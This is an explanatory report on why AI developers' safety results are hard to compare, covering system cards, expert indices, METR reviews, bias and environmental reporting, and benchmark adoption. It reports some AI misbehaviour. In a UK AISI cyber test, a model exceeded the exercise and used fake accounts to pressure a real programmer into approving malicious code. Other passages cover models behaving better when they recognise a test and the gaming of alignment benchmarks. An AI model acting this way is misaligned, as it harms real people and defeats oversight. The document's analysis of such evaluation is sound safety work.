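Safety results also depend on whether developers test a model with its safeguards. A test of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 measures the model and its public filters together, while a test of Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, comes closer to measuring the model alone. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a developer that tests its model without filters will usually get worse safety scores than one that tests the finished product.

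The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published two days apart in September 2026 contain few safety results that can be compared directly, even on cybersecurity, which both companies test heavily. Both reported ExploitBench scores, which could be compared if the models had the same tools and number of attempts. But Astra scored perfectly, so the benchmark can't measure how far ahead of another model it is, even setting aside doubts about contamination. OpenAI's version with newer software vulnerabilities would allow a much better comparison if other developers ran it under the same conditions.

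The companies' overall verdicts are harder still to compare. OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity capability "Critical" under its own framework. In the summary of its card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released, which compares it only with earlier Claude models. A government official could not tell from these statements which of the two is more dangerous.

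### How much there is to read

In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model cards and system cards totalling roughly 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Their project, Free Systems, tried to fit the most useful findings about each model onto a card the size of a Pokémon card.

The total works out at about 21,600 words per document. Campsie and colleagues also give an average of 30,700 words for the system cards alone, but they don't say how many of the 22 documents are system cards. Both figures can be right if no more than 15 are. Fifteen system cards would account for 460,500 words and leave about 2,200 for each of the other seven documents, while 16 would exceed the total.

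Anthropic's reports are the longest on average and probably raise the overall average length. Free Systems' project website, *Model Cards*, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. Campsie and colleagues describe it as the longest OpenAI card in their collection, so every OpenAI card they collected must be shorter than the average system card.

Longer cards aren't necessarily easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards concentrate on capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. The number of quantitative results ranges from a handful to dozens. Even when two developers use the same benchmark, they may set up the evaluation differently.

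Coverage over time is also uneven. The website now has 28 entries, including nine for OpenAI models, seven for Anthropic models and only one for an xAI model. Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, the first Grok model with extensive documentation. Changes in safety are therefore much harder to track across xAI's models than across OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Grading developers instead of models

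One way around the lack of shared tests is to ask experts to grade everything a developer does about safety. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) does this for nine developers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. FLI collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts in AI and its governance graded the developers. FLI averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the area grades.

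| Developer | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered FLI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | No |
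| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The risk assessment grade covers a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities and its use of outside testers, among other things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, so the experts saw less difference between the leading developers' testing than the overall ranking suggests.

FLI's grades are careful expert opinions rather than measurements. FLI set no fixed weights, so one expert could give the most weight to outside testing and another to controlled trials with people. Not every expert graded every area, and FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. A small difference in score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but its score is only 0.02 points below 2.3, where a C+ starts on the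 US scale that FLI uses.

A more serious problem is that the index partly measures openness. FLI relies mainly on public documents, can't verify what developers tell it, and acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice. The five developers that answered its survey hold the top five places. Answering may have raised their grades, because it gives the experts more evidence to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators, but developers with better practices may also be more willing to answer.

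The current harms column gives some idea of how grades change when more of the evidence comes from outsiders. Four of its nine indicators are safety benchmarks from Stanford and other outside groups, which don't depend on what the developer chose to report. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got an F for risk assessment but did better than Meta on current harms. The comparison is imperfect because the current harms column also covers privacy, military use and the handling of major incidents.

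The index also reflects FLI's own policy views. One indicator is whether a developer endorsed an October 2025 statement, which FLI organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A reader who disagrees with that policy would discount the indicator, though it is only one of ten in its area. The index is a useful summary of how informed critics see these companies, but it can't show whether one company's model is safer than another's.

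### Why developers write their own safety tests

Requiring every developer to use only the same public tests would be a mistake, because public tests become saturated. This is a serious problem for dangerous capabilities, since a test that a model passes easily can't show how much more the model could do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had this problem with Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR couldn't set a limit. To do so from testing alone, it would have needed to develop harder tasks.

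METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on trends in earlier models and partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. When tests are no longer enough to support a judgement, outside evaluators rely more on what the developer is willing to share.

Some details are also dangerous to publish. A full set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and a working jailbreak remains useful to attackers until the developer fixes it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all the company's safety information, which are misuse and commercial sensitivity, for example about computing power and training. Preventing misuse protects the public, while commercial secrecy mainly protects Anthropic, so it matters which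 reason explains a particular omission.

New risks also require new tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work with the model on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements. According to system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days.

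No standard quiz would have measured this, but the results only allow a comparison between two Claude models, not with a model from OpenAI or Google. They are also estimates of what would have happened without the model, which is weaker evidence than results from a control group that worked without it.

The results also need interpretation. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for chemical and biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Unless a developer specifies this, the decision rests mostly on its own judgement, even when the test is well run.

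These are good arguments for keeping some test material private, but much weaker ones for keeping the method private. A developer can withhold the attacks it used and still publish how many attempts it allowed, which safeguards were on and how it scored the answers. Few attackers would learn anything from these details, and readers could at least see when two scores were not comparable.

### The case for publishing the evidence

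Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no developer has made public claims covering all the important questions. She sees these as more basic problems than a lack of shared tests, and they mean that sending in auditors to check the existing claims would achieve little. Most of all, she wants much more concrete evidence from developers and outside investigators, with as much of it as possible made public.

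Competing developers face social and legal obstacles to sharing details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Cotra often talks to researchers who read rival companies' cards for ideas about training and monitoring, but the cards usually lack the detail needed to copy a method. With that detail, another developer could run the same test on its own model, which is the most direct way to get two comparable results.

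Cotra also wants scientists outside the companies to take part. A catastrophe could harm them, but they would gain much less than employees from faster development, so they might balance safety and speed differently. Finally, published evidence would let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well or was just friendly to the company.

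Cotra is involved in METR's investigations, so she has an interest in more work of this kind. She also accepts that full transparency is impossible. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much unpublished evidence can matter. The first covered Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August with some material removed. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought so mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and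 alignment training.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An outsider who compared only the conclusions would see that two organisations rated the risk "low" but would miss most of the differences in their reasons. Those reasons affect how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low as models improve, but an argument that models aren't capable enough to do much damage gets weaker with each new model.

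The review was also fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove anything it wanted. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions, so its control over the review did not visibly soften the result. One case can't show how often unpublished evidence is unfavourable, but in this case Anthropic's public report made its monitoring look better than the internal report did.

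METR had much better access for a later review of the risk that AI will speed up AI research. It used a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a lot of other private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had as of July 15. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its September system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate the company's research was in line with current trends.

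Outsiders can't properly check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz gives METR's central estimate as a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as three. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be especially valuable.

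Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. This concern is a problem for Cotra's proposal. Developers could probably publish a good monitoring method without speeding anyone up much. But evidence about how AI accelerates one developer's research may also show competitors how to accelerate theirs, so the details that would best help outsiders judge the risk could also increase it. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

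METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. This is a useful compromise because readers know how much they are taking on trust. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. This should improve METR's judgements but won't by itself make them easier for others to check.

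Results would be easier to compare if the same outside evaluator examined several developers at once. METR tried this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers all four over the same month. A shared evaluator removes many of the differences in method that make system cards hard to compare, but in this study each developer had some control over what METR saw. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

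### When a model recognises a test

Even identical tests can give misleading results if a model detects that it is being tested. A safety test is supposed to show how the model will behave in ordinary use, but if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its score will overstate how safely it normally behaves.

The UK AI Security Institute faced the question of why safety results from different developers are hard to compare after it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used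 fake accounts to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about why. The scores would look the same whether better training had made the newer models safer or the models had become better at noticing that they were in a test.

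Simple arithmetic shows why. If a model recognises a share r of the tests, then:

measured misbehaviour = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose an old model never recognises tests and misbehaves in 20% of them. Its successor recognises 80% of the tests, always behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 20% of the rest, so it misbehaves in only 4% of the tests overall (0.2 × 0.2). In ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, the successor would be no safer than the old model.

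Even a perfect score can be weak evidence if the model recognised most of the runs as tests. If a model behaves well in 100 independent runs, a standard 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3%. If it recognised 90 of those runs as tests, only the other ten are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper limit for that behaviour rises to about 26%.

Recognizing a test can also lower a model's safety score. A model that thinks its environment is simulated may take risks that it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt. The error therefore has no fixed direction that readers could correct for.

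Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model might recognise a test without writing about it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August risk report and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Cotra raises the related problem that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

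In comparisons between developers, how often each model recognises that it is being tested matters as much as its score. If a developer makes its tests more realistic, its model will probably recognise fewer of them and so misbehave in more of them. The developer could then look worse than a rival whose tests are easy to recognise, even if its model is safer.

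## Why do reports say so little about bias, privacy and environmental cost?

Developers seem to leave these topics out mainly because reporting on them wins few customers and can be embarrassing. Some of the topics also lack good measures, but that doesn't explain why developers say so little about energy use, since Meta has reported it in detail for most of its models.

The fullest evidence comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which examines social-impact evaluations. These cover bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups or languages, privacy, environmental cost, financial cost, and the labour behind a model, such as data labelling and the screening of harmful material. The study reviews 186 first-party reports that accompanied model releases between 2018 and September 2025, and 183 later sources, of which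 152 were entirely third-party. It also includes interviews with ten people who build, evaluate or govern models.

### How much detail do the reports give?

The researchers scored every report from 0 to 3 on each topic. They adjusted the scale for environmental and financial cost, where a developer may publish figures about its hardware instead of a test result.

| Score | Example for bias | Example for environmental cost |
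|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of bias, or only a generic remark | No mention |
| 1 | "Our model can exhibit bias" | The type of chip and hours of use, from which others could estimate energy |
| 2 | A score on a named bias benchmark, with little about the method | A figure for emissions, with no explanation of how the developer calculated it |
| 3 | The score plus the data, metric, test design and limitations | The figure plus its context and calculation |

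The scale measures only how much detail a report gives, so a developer with a badly biased model can earn a 3 by describing the bias thoroughly. Individual researchers did the scoring and others spot-checked it, but they didn't calculate how often two researchers would have given the same score.

First-party reporting averaged 0.72 and third-party reporting 2.62. The averages by topic, combined here from the study's breakdowns, show where the gaps are.

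| Topic | Average in the 186 release reports | Average in third-party evaluations | Third-party evaluations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.90 | 2.7 | 1,192 |
| Unequal performance | 0.70 | 3.0 | 290 |
| Bias | 0.69 | 2.8 | 360 |
| Environmental cost | 0.64 | 2.4 | 132 |
| Financial cost | 0.54 | 1.0 | 160 |
| Privacy | 0.27 | 2.5 | 136 |
| Labour | 0.12 | None | 0 |

The gap between 0.72 and 2.62 is partly due to the scoring method. A developer that ignores privacy gets a 0, while third parties are scored only on the evaluations they ran. Weighting every topic equally and counting the missing labour evaluations as zero lowers the third-party average to about 2.1.

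The researchers also found third-party papers by searching for these topics, with phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by a keyword, and mostly kept peer-reviewed work. A peer-reviewed paper about bias nearly always explains how it measured bias. A release report has to cover everything about a model, so it would probably score lower even if its developer were conscientious.

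Google's bias reporting scores lower than third-party evaluations of its models, mostly because some releases had no bias evaluation rather than because the evaluations were thin. Its reporting averages 1.6 across the 13 releases that the study scores individually, compared with 2.8 for the third-party evaluations. Four of the 13 releases had no bias evaluation, and the other nine average 2.3.

The 186 release reports average only 0.55, so the 0.72 probably includes results that developers published later. Those results made up 13% of the first-party data and tended to be more detailed, but they can arrive too late to help anyone choose a model. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after its release.

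Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the type of organisation, the year and whether the model was open. First-party reports still scored much lower on every topic except labour, where there was no third-party work to compare them with. But the regression can't correct for how the researchers found their sources.

They put the share of first-party reports that cover labour at 12.12%. Their quarterly averages imply that at most 19 of the 186 release reports, or about 10%, cover it, so the 12.12% may also include later documents. Either way, very few developers describe who did this work or under what conditions.

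### Has reporting got worse?

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined over time, especially on environmental cost and bias. Their quarterly figures, when combined by year, are strong evidence of a decline for environmental cost but only weak evidence of one for bias.

| Year | Release reports | Bias | Privacy | Environmental cost | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.73 |
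| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The overall average fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 0.66 in the third. The average for bias reached 1.09 in the third quarter, its highest level since early 2023, while environmental cost stayed very low at 0.18. But that quarter had only 11 reports, so a single report scoring 3 instead of 0 would raise a topic's average by 0.27.

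The mix of developers also changes from quarter to quarter. Some, including xAI, Tencent and SenseTime, scored zero on every topic. A quarter with more of their releases will look worse even if no developer has changed its reporting.

Following one developer over time avoids this problem. Meta scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only 1 for Llama 3 in April 2024, and it hasn't scored higher since. These scores are better evidence of a decline in bias reporting than the industry average. However, Meta scored 3 on environmental cost for six of its seven releases, including Llama 4 in April 2025.

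Google scored 0 for reporting environmental cost at the release of all four versions of Gemini, its closed model, but 1 or 2 for three of the four versions of Gemma, which anyone can download. Google evidently knows how to produce such figures, so it seems to have chosen not to report them for Gemini.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a different sample of 754 notable AI models. The share whose developers directly published energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell sharply. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the only model with such figures among the 20 most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models.

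### What the interviewees said

The interviews suggest several reasons for the gaps, but these are closer to informed guesses than to evidence about particular decisions. The researchers recruited the ten interviewees through their own contacts. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The interview guide also called for showing interviewees charts of the trends before asking for explanations, which may have encouraged them to find reasons for a decline.

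One interviewee, who designs models at a company, said in autumn 2025 that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Meta's bias reporting had already become much thinner by April 2024, so the climate of 2025 may have prolonged the decline but can't have started it.

Another company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Concern for reputation can also encourage testing. According to a university researcher, companies focus on toxic output because they understand it as a business risk, while bias and unequal performance are less obvious to them. This fits the scores, since sensitive content is the topic developers cover best. A company can avoid most of the embarrassment of a high emissions figure by not publishing it, but an offensive answer can embarrass the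 company whether or not it publishes tests.

Several interviewees blamed a lack of good measures. Bias depends heavily on context, and one company evaluator described designing new tests as "incredibly time consuming". The lack of measures convincingly explains the sparse reporting on privacy and labour, but is a less convincing explanation for environmental cost. Emissions depend on the local electricity supply, and a non-profit employee said that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are. This makes emissions hard for smaller developers to estimate, but Google can't easily use that excuse because it owns its computing clusters.

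The most general explanation is that nobody with influence over developers asks for the results. The interviewee who mentioned the political climate said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This lack of demand could explain gaps on all seven topics, including those that developers know how to measure.

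### How one bias benchmark survived

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is one of the few bias tests that still appear in system cards. It dates from 2022 and asks multiple-choice questions in two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer. It might mention an older and a younger job applicant and ask which one was bad with computers. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. The other version adds the missing fact, so a model that still follows the stereotype may get the answer wrong. Testers look at how many answers are correct and whether the errors lean towards the stereotype.

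Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used the bias benchmark BBQ. In at least two system cards, Anthropic has given it a section of about two pages, alongside a test of political bias. The political test takes up about three pages in the card with the shorter treatment of safeguards and about one page in the other. Bias gets much less attention in the summaries that most people read. In the summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic mentions only that the model performs much like earlier ones on prompts about several topics, including "bias and integrity".

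The bias benchmark BBQ still appears deep inside system cards, while launch posts in 2025 had no bias benchmarks. It has probably lasted because it is cheap to run and a program can score the answers. But it covers a narrow kind of bias, so a model could do well on it and still give worse advice to some groups or write stereotyped stories.

A BBQ score reported without an explanation of the method is also easy to misread. LLM Reference's *BBQ Ambig*, a directory entry for the ambiguous half of the benchmark, describes the metric as a bias score for which higher is better. In the benchmark's original design, though, zero means no measured bias and a high positive score means answers tend to follow stereotypes. A score reported this way would be rated 2 on the 0–3 scale.

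### What can outsiders find out for themselves?

Most of the seven topics include some properties that outsiders can test and others that only the developer can disclose. Outsiders could still run BBQ on any public model if every developer stopped reporting it, but they can't find out how much electricity a model's training used by questioning the model.

| Topic | What outsiders can test | What only the developer can disclose |
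|---|---|---|
| Bias | Whether answers follow stereotypes | The full makeup of the training data |
| Privacy | Whether the model repeats personal data | Which users' data went into training |
| Environmental cost | The energy needed to run a downloadable model | The energy and water used in training |
| Financial cost | The price of completing a task | The cost of building the model |
| Labour | Very little | Who did the work, where, and for what pay |

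Third-party evaluations follow this division closely. Closed models account for 164 of the 360 bias evaluations (46%) but 9 of the 132 environmental ones (7%). Reuel and colleagues found 29 third-party evaluations of bias in Anthropic's models and none of the models' environmental cost.

Outsiders can estimate training emissions if they know enough about the hardware. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) compares such estimates with developers' own figures, starting from 292 models and leaving out unreliable figures and outliers. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure, and 82% were within a factor of three. That is accurate enough to distinguish a small training run from a huge one, but not to rank two similar models. The comparison is also weak evidence of how accurate estimates would be for closed models whose developers publish nothing. Fewer than 0.2% of the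 models covered had any published environmental footprint.

When developers don't publish figures, weak guesses can spread. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated a claim that each query takes about 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much as a Google search. They traced the claim to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection to OpenAI, combined with a 2009 figure for the energy used by a Google search. Developers that withhold their figures can therefore get a worse reputation than their actual energy use would justify.

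### Are developers disclosing less?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best measure of what developers disclose. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each piece of information the company makes public, such as the size of its training data or the energy used in training. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

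Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe this as a deterioration, but they had also changed most of the criteria. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some criteria became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Others became more lenient, and a company can now earn a point for energy use by naming the supplier that holds the data.

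Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* mentions the new criteria before giving the averages, but the chapter highlights in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* give the same averages without mentioning the new criteria.

The set of companies also changed between the two years. Comparing only the companies included in both years removes most of the fall.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average |
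|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 40.7 |
| Eight companies scored in both years | 52.9 | 47.1 |
| The six of those eight that wrote their own reports both times | 52.8 | 52.2 |

The fall in the second row is only about a third of the 17-point fall. Four companies that were not in the 2024 edition (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5 in 2025, which pulled the overall average down.

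Most of the rest disappears when Anthropic and Mistral are excluded. Both wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the index team had to compile theirs from public documents. Companies that write their own reports can include previously unpublished information, and in 2024 they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. The two smaller groups leave out AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly.

The changed criteria could still have raised or lowered these scores. To find out by how much, someone would have to score the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators.

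The nearly flat average in the last row also hides large changes in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29, OpenAI 14, Google six and Amazon two. So several of the largest developers either disclosed less or failed to keep up with harder questions, but transparency probably didn't fall across the whole industry.

Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared, so the new criteria can't explain all of the losses. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, but it gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Wan and colleagues found that ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

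For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information it withheld was proprietary. Google said that figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets and that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact. The point about standards is reasonable, because readers who don't know which method a company used could easily misjudge its emissions. Meta, for example, reported 1,999 tons of emissions from training Llama 4 based on the local electricity supply, but zero after counting its purchases of clean energy.

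But IBM and Writer answered every question about computing power, including energy and water use. IBM also published the cost of building its Granite 3 8B model, about $10 million. The model is fairly small, so IBM may have had less to lose by revealing the details.

Both companies sell mainly to other businesses, as do AI21 Labs and Amazon. These four averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. This supports the interviewees' view that developers report what their customers want to know, although four companies are a small sample and Amazon scored only 39.

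## Does what developers report change what researchers study?

Developers' reports probably have some influence on what researchers study, but most of the evidence is indirect. Several recent papers compare the benchmarks developers report with those used in academic research, or examine why researchers adopt some benchmarks and ignore others. None follows the same benchmarks over time, so they can't show whether a report changed what researchers studied.

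Reports and research could cover the same properties because researchers test whatever appears in launch posts, knowing that readers and reviewers will recognise it. Developers could instead be choosing from tests researchers have already built. Or both groups could be responding to new model abilities. Once models can use a web browser, developers want to advertise this ability and researchers want to study it, without either group needing to look at the other's work.

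These explanations predict different patterns in time.

| Explanation | Research use before a developer first reports the benchmark | Research use afterwards | Similar benchmarks that no developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers follow developers | Low, or growing at an ordinary rate | Growth speeds up | No change at that point |
| Developers pick from research | Already high or growing fast | Growth continues much as before | Were already less popular |
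| Both respond to new abilities | Starts to grow when models become able to do the task | Growth continues | Grow at about the same time |

More than one explanation can hold for a single benchmark. Rein and colleagues published GPQA for research on oversight, and Anthropic reported it within four months, so here a developer adopted a benchmark from research. GPQA's fame may then have attracted researchers who had no interest in oversight. Developers and researchers also overlap, since people in industry write a growing share of benchmarks. If OpenAI's staff publish a benchmark and OpenAI then reports it, counting this as a developer following research would be misleading.

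### Earlier arguments

Researchers were already converging on a few tests before launch posts took their current form. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined dataset use from 2015 to 2020 and found that researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets and often borrowed datasets designed for other tasks. Across the field, the favoured datasets came from a few elite institutions. A later summary, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (Koch, 2023), puts the sample at 43,140 papers.

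Overlap between what developers report and what researchers study is weak evidence that the reports influence the research. If researchers tend to converge on a few datasets anyway, developers looking for a well-known test will choose some of the same ones.

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, who all worked at Google or DeepMind, argued that a method's success depends partly on whether it suits the tests that happen to be popular. They took the scores of 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and ranked the models again using different subsets of the tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three. Researchers put more work into methods that look successful, so the choice of tests can affect what they study next.

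Their main example was GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. They found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models had used GLUE, which suggests that it was close to compulsory for a successful paper. But they checked only successful papers, so the finding can't show how many researchers used other tests and got less attention. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve matching two or more pieces of text, which favours transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

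Dehghani and colleagues also noted that a benchmark can suddenly become popular when a highly influential paper uses it. Their example was a 2016 test of whether models make verbs agree with their subjects, which became more popular after researchers used it to show an advantage of older recurrent networks over transformers. A launch post could plausibly have the same effect, since it reaches many more people than most papers. However, Dehghani and colleagues gave no figures for the test's use before and after, and their example involved research papers rather than a company announcement.

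Bommasani (2023), in *Evaluation for Change*, argued more generally that evaluation can change a field, and that its power to do so comes from adoption. If so, even an excellent test of bias will change little if few people run it, and a developer that includes a benchmark in a widely read table can give it influence that its designers couldn't. But Bommasani also conjectured that evaluation was losing power to other forces in language research. In that case, developers may affect research more through the models they build than through the scores they publish.

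### Do reports and research cover the same things?

Two studies from 2026 compared developers' reports with academic papers. One found a difference and the other didn't, mainly because they looked at different properties.

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, compared the form of the tests. They divided benchmarks into three types:

- Response-centred benchmarks judge a final answer to a fixed question.
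- Task-driven benchmarks add tools, web access or several steps, but still mainly judge the outcome.
- Interactive benchmarks let the model's actions affect what it encounters next, and judge the whole course of events.

The researchers compared 360 academic benchmark papers from 2024 to 2026 with 43 families of benchmarks from the latest model cards or technical reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team. Task-driven and interactive tests were more prominent in the developers' reports, and the overall mix of benchmark types differed significantly between the two groups (χ² = 7.09, p = 0.029).

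The difference is statistically significant but fairly small. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is √(7.09 / 403), or about 0.13.

The design also tends to make developers look ahead of researchers. It compares developers' latest reports with more than two years of academic work. Even if both groups had moved towards interactive tests at the same pace, the academic average would lag because it includes papers from 2024. The comparison also counts every benchmark developers use but only new benchmarks on the academic side, so it leaves out researchers who run somebody else's interactive benchmark.

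Xuan and colleagues present the result as descriptive. They suggest that academics care more about comparing and reproducing results, while companies need to know how their products behave over long tasks. Cost may be another reason, since interactive tests often need long runs and specially built environments that small research groups may struggle to afford. So some researchers might want to follow developers but be unable to.

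Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, compared content instead. They wanted to know how many benchmarks include the conditions that make work inside an organisation difficult. For example, working out an employee's length of service after a merger may take only simple arithmetic, but the facts may be scattered among several documents and people, some of which conflict. The researchers defined six such conditions:

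- dependence on other people's tasks
- scattered or conflicting information
- limits on who may decide
- timing
- conflicting interests
- changes while the work is under way

Of 522 prominent benchmarks, 118 (23%) are presented as including at least one of the six. The share is practically the same for developers and researchers: 22% (36 of 166) of benchmarks that at least two of five developers had reported since 2023, and 22% (72 of 321) of benchmark papers that had won an award or a prominent slot at a major conference. Only 13 of those 321 papers also belonged to another group in the study, so overlap doesn't explain the match.

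| | Xuan and colleagues | Barres and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' side | 43 benchmark families in the latest reports of four developers | 166 benchmarks reported by at least two of five developers, January 2023 to October 2026 |
| Research side | 360 benchmark papers, 2024 to 2026 | 321 recognised conference papers, 2023 to 2026 |
| Property compared | Form of the test | Organisational conditions |
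| Result | Developers use more task-driven and interactive tests | 22% in both groups |

With groups this size, chance could hide a difference of up to about 8 percentage points in either direction. Some individual conditions are slightly more common in one group than the other. Limits on who may decide appear in 8% of the developers' benchmarks and 4% of the conference papers, while changing conditions appear in 7% of the benchmarks and 10% of the papers.

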